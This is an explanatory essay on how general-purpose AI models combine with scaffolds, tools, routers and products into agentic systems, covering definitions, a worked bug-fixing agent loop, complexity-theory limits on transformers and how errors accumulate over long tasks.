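# How general-purpose AI models' capabilities combine into larger systems

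## Models, systems and products

A general-purpose AI model is a large mathematical function, learned from data, that can do many different tasks without being built for any one of them. The same model can translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write computer code. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models. People usually use these models through products such as ChatGPT, which combine one or more models with ordinary software. Much of what a product can do depends on that software.

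Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Developers set the weights in two main stages, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the behaviour they want. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The weights usually stay fixed after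 release.

Engineers call running a trained model "inference". For a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or parts of words), and the output is a set of probabilities for the next token. A short program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model by itself only returns output for input; it does not open files, send messages or keep a record of the exchange. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier question because the software around the model includes the earlier conversation in the new input. The context window limits how much fits. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines it as the maximum number of tokens in one inference call, counting both input and output.

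### A bug report

Suppose a firm sells an accounting program of half a million lines of code, and a customer in New York reports that an invoice issued on the evening of 31 March is dated 1 April. An engineer can paste the report into a bare model, which returns a list of likely causes, probably with time zones near the top. If the engineer also pastes in the right file, the model returns a corrected version. The engineer still has to find that file among thousands, apply the change and test it.

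A scaffold takes over much of this work. It is the software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages what goes into its context window. A model in a scaffold is an agent when it takes actions and uses the results of each to choose the next. Starting from the same bug report, an agent can search the code for where the program sets a date, open those files, run the existing tests, change a line and run the tests again. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a one-line request to fix a bug leads to several rounds of reading, testing and editing.

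In each round, the model still produces only text. It writes a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to run something, such as a search or a program. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this call is only a proposal, which the scaffold has to check and then either reject or carry out, returning the result.

Many recent authors call this software a harness. Some use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool definitions that developers assemble beforehand, and reserve "harness" for the software that executes them. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, argue that this division does not hold in practice, because the running software keeps reassembling the instructions and tools. Their definition of the harness excludes the model's weights and whatever the agent works on, which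 in the example is the accounting program.

The firm could also change the model. It could take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on old bug reports and the fixes its engineers accepted. The resulting custom model may identify the right files sooner and write fixes in the firm's own style. Like the base model, it cannot open files on its own, so it also needs a scaffold.

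A product is an AI system that a company offers to users, together with its price, access rules and support. A bug-fixing product might start an agent whenever a customer files a report, block its access to payment records, and hold each fix until an engineer approves it. These rules determine whether a firm will let the agent work on its code and whether customers receive the fixes, but they don't make the model better at finding bugs.

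### Where the model ends and the system begins

An AI system is a model together with everything needed to use it, such as software, tools, data and an interface. Writers on AI have drawn the boundary between model and system in many places. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of AI models, and found that many of them don't clearly separate the two. They propose that, for present-day neural networks, the model is the trained parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) plus the architecture, which specifies exactly how those numbers turn input into output. They count everything else as part of the system or as data passing through it.

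| Element | What it is | Part of the model, for Sun and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | The learned numbers and the rules for applying them | Yes |
| Adapter | A small set of extra trained weights attached to a base model | Yes |
| Prompt | The input text, including a developer's standing instructions | No |
| Document store | Files that the software searches for relevant passages | No |
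| Temperature | A setting that affects which token the software picks | No |
| Filter | A check that blocks harmful input or output | Only in some cases, if it has trained parameters |

The filter is harder to classify because a list of banned words contains nothing learned, whereas many modern filters are small neural networks. Sun and colleagues have a further rule that trained parts form one model when they work together on a single inference and are no use for it separately. A trained filter produces its result on its own, so it is more natural to count it as a second, smaller model inside the same system.

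The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places some duties on providers of general-purpose models and others on providers of AI systems. Under the Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. An AI system is machine-based, operates with some degree of autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves.

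The European Commission adds a rule of thumb that a model is presumably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetical operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model can meet these criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them. A separate threshold applies to firms that modify someone else's model. The AI Act has no category for agents. In guidance from its AI Act service desk, the Commission reasons that the rules for models and for systems both cover agents, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface.

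Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that show why the distinction between a model and the system built around it matters. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, over obscene material that it produced. The court held the system's builders at fault because components they had added around the model had led it to produce the material. The Italian case instead concerned the model itself. The country's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, though the model's weights may still have held what it had learned from that data.

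*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a compound AI system as one that does its work "using multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". (A retriever is a program that fetches relevant documents.) A model, by contrast, is "simply a statistical model". The paper's argument for compound systems is partly economic. In its hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that draws many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. AlphaCode 2, a Google system, used this kind of design, generating up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filtering them.

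Test scores are also harder to interpret when a system calls a model several times. Google's Gemini scored 83.7% on MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) of examination questions, when the prompt included five worked examples. It scored 90.04% when software drew 32 reasoned answers from it and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed. The model's weights were the same both times, and Google's launch announcement gave the higher score as Gemini's. Some companies now use the term "system" in the documents they publish about their models. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7.

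### Capability and use, training and prompting

Capability is what a model or system can do when someone sets it up well and asks for it, while use is what people actually do with it. A model may be able to correct the invoice date a year before anyone at the accounting firm connects it to the code. Tests run before release measure capability, usually on well-defined tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between the results and how useful systems are in practice.

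A product can also deliberately withhold capability. Anthropic's Fable models are strong at cybersecurity, and automated checks examine every request to them, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. When a request concerns offensive hacking, a less capable Opus model usually answers it instead. Most customers therefore cannot use this skill, although it remains in Fable's weights.

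Further training and prompting are easy to confuse because both can change how a model behaves. Training changes the model's weights, and the change persists in every later call, while a prompt changes only the input. Guo and colleagues describe how one model, with its weights frozen, adapts to instructions, examples, retrieved documents and tool descriptions. If the accounting firm puts its coding rules at the top of each prompt, it is still using the same model as everyone else, and the rules stop having an effect once they drop out of the context window. Training a model on a thousand past fixes would give the firm a different model, even if both models gave much the same answer to the customer's report.

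### Three hard cases

Some models reason at length before they answer, writing out intermediate steps called a "chain of thought". This takes extra time and computing power, and has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these "reasoning systems", but under the definitions above, a single model can do this alone. The steps are more output from the same weights, and nothing outside the model responds to them. In the Gemini test with 32 answers, by contrast, separate software made the calls and compared the results. Users see a long wait and then an answer in both cases, so they cannot tell from the wait alone which one they are using.

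A chatbot with web search is a system, since the pages it finds come from outside the weights. Whether it is also an agent depends on what directs the search. In one design, the software runs every question through a search engine and pastes the results into the prompt. Guo and colleagues would not call that an agent, because nothing in it revises its behaviour as results come in. Zaharia and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model in ChatGPT Plus determined when and how to call each tool while answering. If the model can read a page, find the page unhelpful and search again, the chatbot is a modest agent. Many products use both designs, depending on the question.

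The hardest case is a single service that passes requests to several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as "a unified system" made of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as its example of a model and ChatGPT as its example of a system. OpenAI's description fits the definitions better, because the fast model and the reasoning model could each answer alone. Some single models also contain a router, which sends each token to one of several "expert" sub-networks, but Sun and colleagues count the whole as one model because the experts cannot work separately. OpenAI later rolled back GPT-5's router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source saying that the router had reduced daily use, because reasoning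 models can take minutes to answer.

ChatGPT still uses routing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, choosing "GPT-6" in the menu runs GPT-6 Sol at most effort levels and GPT-6 Astra at the highest. When subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance at the highest level, ChatGPT automatically switches them to a GPT-5.6 model.

Users do not always learn that a product has switched models. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that sensitive conversations might move to another model message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send suspicious requests for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. According to a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer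 forum, notices of these switches would be added, which suggests that there were none at first. When Anthropic's apps switch models, they show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it.

Routing has made models harder to evaluate. When outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's software refused the prompts that its filters had flagged or, in Anthropic's own apps, sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Claude Code, the scaffold in some of the tests, recorded the switch in a separate log event. An evaluator who overlooked that event would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Routing could also affect a firm that asks the model to fix a bug in its password checks. The filters might flag the bug report as a hacking attempt, and a weaker model might then write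 the fix.

The same weights can be used in many different systems, which raises three questions. The first is how much of an agent's success comes from its scaffold, its further training or the product around it, and whether a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. The second is why the results are so hard to predict, given that a model's developer does not know what others will build with it. The third is how long it takes people to build these systems and who gains from them. The histories of electricity, steam power and computing may suggest answers, since much of their value also came from what people built around them.

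## How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

The core of an agent is a short loop. The scaffold sends text to a model, runs any tool call the model returns, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. With this loop, a model that only returns text can find and fix a bug, such as the wrong date on the accounting firm's invoice.

### One bug report, call by call

Before first calling the model, the scaffold assembles a prompt. According to OpenAI, Codex's prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each tool, the folders the agent may change, the actions that need approval, the current folder and finally the user's request. Each item has a label that sets its priority, so a developer's instructions outrank a user's.

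The accounting firm's request is the customer's complaint, and the prompt does not yet contain any of the program's half a million lines. The model's output is a tool call requesting a search of the project folder for `invoice_date`. The scaffold checks that its rules allow the search, runs it and finds fourteen matching lines in six files. It then adds the tool call and the matching lines to the prompt and calls the model a second time. The whole task might take eight calls:

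| Call | What the model's output requests | What the scaffold adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for `invoice_date` | Fourteen matching lines in six files |
| 2 | Open the file that creates invoices | The file, in which one line takes the date from a server clock set to universal time (UTC) |
| 3 | Write a test that issues an invoice at 9 p.m. in New York on 31 March, and run it | The test fails, because the invoice has the date 1 April |
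| 4 | Change the line to use the customer's time zone | Confirmation of the change |
| 5 | Run all the tests | The new test passes, but a test of the monthly sales report fails |
| 6 | Open the code for the sales report | The file, which groups invoices by their UTC date |
| 7 | Make the same change there and run all the tests again | Every test passes |
| 8 | Nothing: the output is a message describing the fix | Nothing: the loop ends |

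The complaint arose because 9 p.m. on 31 March in New York is 1 a.m. on 1 April in UTC. The fifth call shows why the loop is useful. The customer did not mention the sales report, and an engineer who pasted in the first file and accepted the model's correction would have introduced a new bug. The agent found the problem because the scaffold ran the tests and returned the results.

In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

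```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request

repeat:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output

    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop

    for each tool call in output:
        if the rules allow it:
            result = run the tool call
        else:
            result = "not allowed"
        context = context + result

    if the limit on calls or spending has been reached:
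        stop
    if context is nearly full:
        context = a shorter version of context
```

Scaffolds usually end the loop when the model's output contains no tool call. That output goes to the user as an answer, an account of finished work or a question. Many scaffolds also limit the number of calls or the cost, since a model can keep calling tools without making progress.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex sends the whole history each time. If every call adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth prompt is 100,000 tokens long, and the fifty prompts together come to about 2.5 million. To save computing power, OpenAI's servers reuse their earlier work on the beginning of a prompt if it is identical to before, so Codex adds new information at the end where it can. Changing the list of tools mid-task means the servers must reprocess most of the next prompt, because the tool descriptions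 come near the beginning.

### What the parts of a scaffold do

Guo and colleagues point out that a model does not by itself determine what it can observe, which actions it may take, where to store information for later, or how to check results and recover from failures. Scaffolds provide these things, some much more extensively than others. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, nearly all for programming. The smallest, a research agent called Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, while some of the others have around a million.

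Tools allow the model's text to have effects. The scaffold gives the model a description of what each tool does and what a call can include. A call to Codex's command-line tool must include a command, and can also set a time limit and the folder where the command runs. Mini-SWE-Agent has only a command-line tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools. All eleven agents find code with exact methods such as ordinary text search, as in the first call above. None uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings.

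Tool calls can also delete files or send data to outsiders, so scaffolds need limits. Gertler and colleagues distinguish sandboxes, which restrict the files and networks that a command can reach, from permissions, which determine which actions inside the sandbox need a person's approval. Even in a secure sandbox, an agent can delete the only copy of a file stored there if the permissions allow it. Strict approval rules don't help once a program has escaped from its sandbox.

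A long task can overfill the context window, since an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. When Codex's history passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. In an early release, users had to enter a command to have the model write a summary, but Codex now shortens the history automatically. Any summary can lose something important. If it leaves out the failed test of the sales report, the agent may say it has finished when the bug is still there.

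Summaries help within one task, but the next task starts with an empty history and the same weights. Some scaffolds therefore store notes in files and load them in later sessions. After fixing the invoice, the agent might record that the program's servers use UTC and that each customer's time zone is in the accounts database, which would save several searches the next time. But notes can go out of date, and Gertler and colleagues observe that old information can mislead an agent even when its instructions are sound.

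Planning lists are a simpler aid. Codex has a tool that takes a list of steps and an explanation, and only updates the plan. The list keeps the remaining steps in one place when the original request is thousands of tokens back. In the invoice example, an entry such as "check other uses of the date" could stay on the list while the agent works on one file for a long time.

A scaffold can also start a subagent, a second loop with its own context window, and give it part of the task. For example, a subagent might read sixty files to find every place where the accounting program turns a time into a date, then return a list of nine lines. The main agent's context then contains the list but not the files. Claude Code lets subagents start further subagents, whereas Aider, another of the eleven agents, deliberately has no subagents. Teams of agents can also check one another's work, but this creates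 its own problems with errors.

Skills are stored instructions for particular kinds of work, and nine of the eleven agents support the same file format for them. They give the model information its training didn't cover, such as how this firm handles changes to tax records. The scaffold usually shows the model a short description of each skill and loads the full text only when a task calls for it. One agent, Hermes, writes new skills for itself. But a skill is only text in the prompt, and Gertler and colleagues stress that the model may not follow it. If an accountant must approve every change to tax records, the firm needs ordinary code that blocks each change until it is approved.

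The last component deals with wrong answers. A bare model returns a faulty correction in the same form as a good one. A scaffold can run tests on the correction, and some scaffolds do so whenever the model's output would otherwise end the loop. A scaffold can also have the model make several attempts and keep the best, as AlphaCode 2 did, but this selection is only as good as the check behind it. If none of the firm's tests involves an evening in New York, ten wrong corrections and one right one may all pass.

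Most of these parts are optional. Mini-SWE-Agent has no subagents, never shortens its history and has no safety controls beyond limits on cost and steps. Yet its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, are in the same range as those of agents a thousand times its size. The scores come from different models and dates, so the comparison is rough. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the extra code in commercial agents mainly provides safety, recovery from failures and control over costs. But other studies have kept the model fixed, changed the scaffold and measured large differences in success.

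### Why so simple a loop adds power

Scaffolds help partly by giving the model information it lacks. Neither the model's weights nor the customer's complaint contains the fact that the sales report groups invoices by UTC date, so the agent learns this only when the scaffold runs a test. But scaffolds also improve results on puzzles and mathematics problems, where the prompt already contains everything needed for a solution. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) offers an explanation for these cases. It proves, assuming an unproved conjecture, that a loop can solve a problem that the model cannot solve in one pass, even if the model does something trivial on each call.

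Suppose five points, A to E, are connected by five one-way links: A→B, A→C, C→D, D→A and D→E. The task is to determine whether a route exists from A to E. The model can only report whether a link runs directly from one given point to another, which amounts to a table lookup. A search program calls the model repeatedly, keeping one list of all the points reached so far and another of the points reached in the latest round.

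| Round | Searching from | Links it asks about | Links that exist | Points reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A→B, A→C, A→D, A→E | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B and C | B→D, B→E, C→D, C→E | C→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | D→E | D→E | A, B, C, D, E |

After nine calls to the model, the program has reached E through C and D. It never checks D→A because A is already on its list, so it cannot get stuck in a loop. If the link D→E did not exist, the third round would add no new points and the program would correctly report that there is no route. In either case, no single call could have determined whether a route exists.

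This method, called breadth-first search, works for any number of points. With N points, it needs at most N² calls and about 3N bits of memory. For a thousand points, that is at most a million calls and about 3,000 bits, enough to store roughly 375 letters of plain text.

Without the search program, the model would receive the full table of links and have to answer at once. Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that apply the same number of layers to a graph of five points as to one of five million. A large enough network could memorise the answers for every five-point graph, since only about a million such graphs exist. The theorem concerns whether one fixed design can be right about graphs of every size.

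### The conjecture behind the proof

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The proof uses four classes of problem, each of which includes the one above it:

| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates, with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input grows | Looking up whether a link exists |
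| TC⁰ | The same kind of circuit, with extra gates that detect whether most of their inputs are on | Multiplying two whole numbers |
| L | A program with very little working memory, enough for a few counters but not for a list of points | Finding whether a route exists when all links run both ways |
| NL | The same kind of program, if it may also guess and needs only one series of guesses to succeed | Finding whether a route exists when links are one-way |

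The number of gates in the circuits can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For L and NL, memory can grow only with the logarithm of that length. In a graph of a million points, twenty bits are enough to store the number of the current point. A guessing program can start at A and guess one link after another without storing the points it has visited. If any series of guesses leads to E, a route exists.

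Finding one-way routes is also one of the hardest problems in NL. A simple conversion turns any other problem in the class into a question about routes by making each possible state of the guessing program a point and each step it may take a link. A circuit that could find routes in every graph could therefore solve every problem in NL.

William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others had already shown that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, under standard assumptions about the precision of its arithmetic. If such a transformer could always find one-way routes, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that it does not, and if they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always find these routes.

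The result still holds if the model first writes a short chain of thought whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Suppose the input has a million symbols and the chain has twenty, each a 0 or a 1. There are only about a million possible chains, and a circuit can check them all at once without many more layers. If the chain had a thousand symbols, the number of possible chains would have 302 digits, and this argument would no longer work.

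The conjecture remains open. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about routes and TC⁰ by assuming that L and NL are different. *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026) also treats the question of whether they differ as unsettled. Gai and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, which fails only if TC⁰, L and NL are all the same class.

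Wide belief in a conjecture is weaker evidence for it than it once seemed. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The next month, both companies proved another long-standing conjecture, about how much arithmetic a certain matrix formula requires. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he lowered his confidence in P≠NP, the best-known conjecture in the field, from 97% to 95% after the first result and raised it to 96% after the second. Neither result directly concerns TC⁰ or NL.

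### Training a model to work without its scaffold

If a loop adds power in this way, developers may not be able to get the same results by training a model on records of the loop running. Gai and colleagues first tested this with tiny transformers of about 680,000 parameters. One task was to write correctly nested brackets, and the other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. The scaffolds searched through possible moves, and some undid moves that seemed unpromising.

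The researchers then fine-tuned the same small models on the traces, the written records of these searches. The fine-tuned models performed about as well as the base models without scaffolds and much worse than the base models with them. Training for longer or on twenty times as many traces barely helped.

Larger models trained on a scaffold's traces came closer to matching its performance. In one Sokoban test, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the model grew. The largest models trained on a different scaffold's traces outperformed that scaffold. Longer reasoning also helped. On arithmetic problems that took twenty steps, models that wrote out up to eighteen steps before answering fell short of the scaffold, while models that wrote out nineteen or all twenty matched it.

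For a more realistic test, the researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba with 1.7 billion parameters, on problems from mathematics competitions. A single attempt solved about 31% of the 500 test problems. The scaffold arranged calls to the model in a tree. In the largest version, the model first attempted each problem in 64 independent calls. In each of 16 further calls, it was given four of those attempts and wrote a new solution. Four more calls did the same with the 16 new solutions, and a final call produced the answer. These 85 calls raised accuracy to 43.6%.

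The researchers joined the text of each successful run into one long transcript and fine-tuned the same model to write such transcripts by itself, ending with the answer. With small trees, the fine-tuned model recovered most of the scaffold's gain. As the trees grew, the scaffold continued to improve, but the fine-tuned models levelled off near 36%, and those trained on the deepest trees did much worse. Training more of the model's weights added only about two percentage points. Switching to a 4-billion-parameter version of the model raised performance above the scaffold's.

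This fits the theory, but the theorem does not fully explain it. The proof covers models that answer after a short chain of thought, but these custom models wrote long transcripts. They may have fallen short because a small model struggles to reproduce a long text without mistakes. The success of the 4-billion-parameter model is also hard to interpret, because a larger model is usually better at mathematics before it sees any traces. The researchers used only fine-tuning on examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers however the model reaches them, might have worked better.

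The findings provide even less evidence about large models that reason at length, because the researchers switched off Qwen's extended reasoning mode and their theorem does not apply to long chains of thought. The model produces each token in such a chain with another pass that takes all the earlier tokens as input, so a long chain is itself a loop with a memory. A reasoning model could solve the five-point example by writing down the points it had reached after each round, just as the search program did. It could also write a short search program and have the scaffold run it.

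Many short chains of thought may not replace one long one. Gai and colleagues cite a proof by Parsa Mirtaheri and others about a related problem, in which links run both ways. One long chain can solve it, but if another standard conjecture holds, a majority vote among many short chains cannot.

The context window limits how long a model can reason in a single call, however. Gai and colleagues also tried their tree of calls on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write proofs for olympiad problems. Trees of five to seven calls gave no clear improvement over a single call. A tree of 40 calls did, but the researchers ran that test only once. The tree's full transcript would have had about 1.4 million tokens, over five times the length of the model's context window, so the researchers could not have trained the model to write it in one go. A scaffold avoids this limit by giving each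 call only the part of the record it needs.

### When a technique moves into the model

Some techniques that began in scaffolds and prompts have become part of later models. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this "system-to-model innovation". Developers first get a model to do a task by adding components around it, then change the model's design or training so that it can do the task without them.

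Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case. Users found that language models solved more problems when prompted to think step by step, and developers built the instruction into their software. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model, announced in 2024, to write a chain of thought without the instruction. OpenAI writes in o1's system card that this training could bring large benefits, but that the added capability also increases risks. The instruction now matters less. *The decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting* found that, for models without reasoning training, the instruction improves results only slightly on average and helps mainly when a model does not already work step by step.

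This case is compatible with Gai and colleagues' results. After training, o1 no longer needs the instruction, but it still has to write out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the model's accuracy rose when it had more time to reason. The small models in the arithmetic test also matched their scaffold only when they wrote out nearly every step.

Schiestle and Imbrie also describe AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It used one neural network to suggest moves, another to estimate which player would win, and a search program to look ahead. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined the two networks into one and learned entirely by playing against itself. After 72 hours of training, it beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0. But AlphaGo Zero still used a search program when it played, so only part of the original system had moved into the model.

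Systems that look up documents have changed in a similar way. They normally use one model to find relevant passages and another to write the answer. OneGen, from researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group, does both with a single model and performed competitively on several benchmarks. The documents stay outside the model's weights, so their owner can add to or correct them without retraining the model.

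The same is now happening with coding agents. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from mistakes. An older model might have needed an instruction in its scaffold to run all the tests after changing the invoice code, but a newer model may do so without one. The scaffold still has to execute the tests, store the files and enforce the firm's rules on who approves a change.

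Schiestle and Imbrie take these cases to mean that people outside the leading AI companies can contribute to progress in models, because building a system around a model costs far less than training one. The same process is a risk for those who sell scaffolds, because if a scaffold's main advantage is a better way of prompting the model to plan or check its work, the next model may have that built in.

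## How errors build up over long tasks, and how systems correct them

A scaffold lets a model spread a task over hundreds of calls, but any call can go wrong. If one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, even a very accurate model will usually fail once the task is long enough. Systems can counter this by checking the work as they go. Adding more agents can also help, but in some designs it makes the mistakes worse.

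### The arithmetic of long tasks

Step accuracy is the chance that a system carries out one step of a task correctly. Suppose that it is the same at every step, p, that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of mistakes at other steps, and that the system never corrects a mistake. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and t steps all succeed with probability p^t. At a step accuracy of 99%, the eight calls that the accounting firm's agent needed to fix the invoice date would all succeed about 92% of the time, but 200 calls would all succeed only about 13% of the time.

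The same formula gives the longest task that a system can complete with a chosen success rate, s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

```
t = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this number of steps the horizon length. It usually sets s at 50%, though many uses require a far higher value.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
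|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When mistakes are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score but makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress. For the same reason, success on a long task can rise abruptly while step accuracy improves gradually.

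The table also shows that tasks must be much shorter for a system to complete them reliably. A system that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only about 10 steps 99% of the time.

### Accuracy that falls as a task goes on

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant, using a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" is worth 12 and "table" is worth −30, and the model receives them in that order, the correct totals are 12 and −18.

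The researchers gave this task to open models from Alibaba and Google with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Larger models went many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge.

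Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The cause could be the growing length of the prompt or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. Mistakes in the history lowered accuracy further, even for the largest models.

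The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a list with many wrong answers may well continue with another one.

Reasoning models mostly didn't show this effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to pursue the right answer rather than continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. The experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

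Cutting old turns out of the prompt helped the models that did not reason, but this works only when a step doesn't depend on the turns that were cut. Telling the models to recheck earlier work was less successful. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

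Small models that write code have a similar weakness. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared showing a model its failed program for repair with asking again without it. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better when they did not see the failure. Seeing their own failed program lowered performance by 6.1 percentage points, while seeing a similar amount of correct code from other problems did not lower it. The difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

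A scaffold can also supply the correct state of the work. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), an exact reminder at every step corrected a model's corrupted counter. A single reminder had no visible effect in 5 of 15 runs, where the model kept counting from its own wrong number. An agent that loses track of its progress may therefore need the correct figure in every prompt.

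Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic tasks, because they seldom have a single correct next step. Sinha and colleagues had to rely on their own judgement when they read through records of failed agents on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one of these failures, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results.

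### Newer models and real tasks

In 2025 Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could look up and add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. The count was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.99%. The developers of all three models have since released much stronger ones.

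Recent models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for working 3D scenes in which one event must set off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, though it fell much less when the model ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps, but declined more gradually when the model ran in Claude Code. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 long command-line tasks and found that they struggled to preserve their progress and turn partial solutions into finished work, as well as to reason about each step.

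Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

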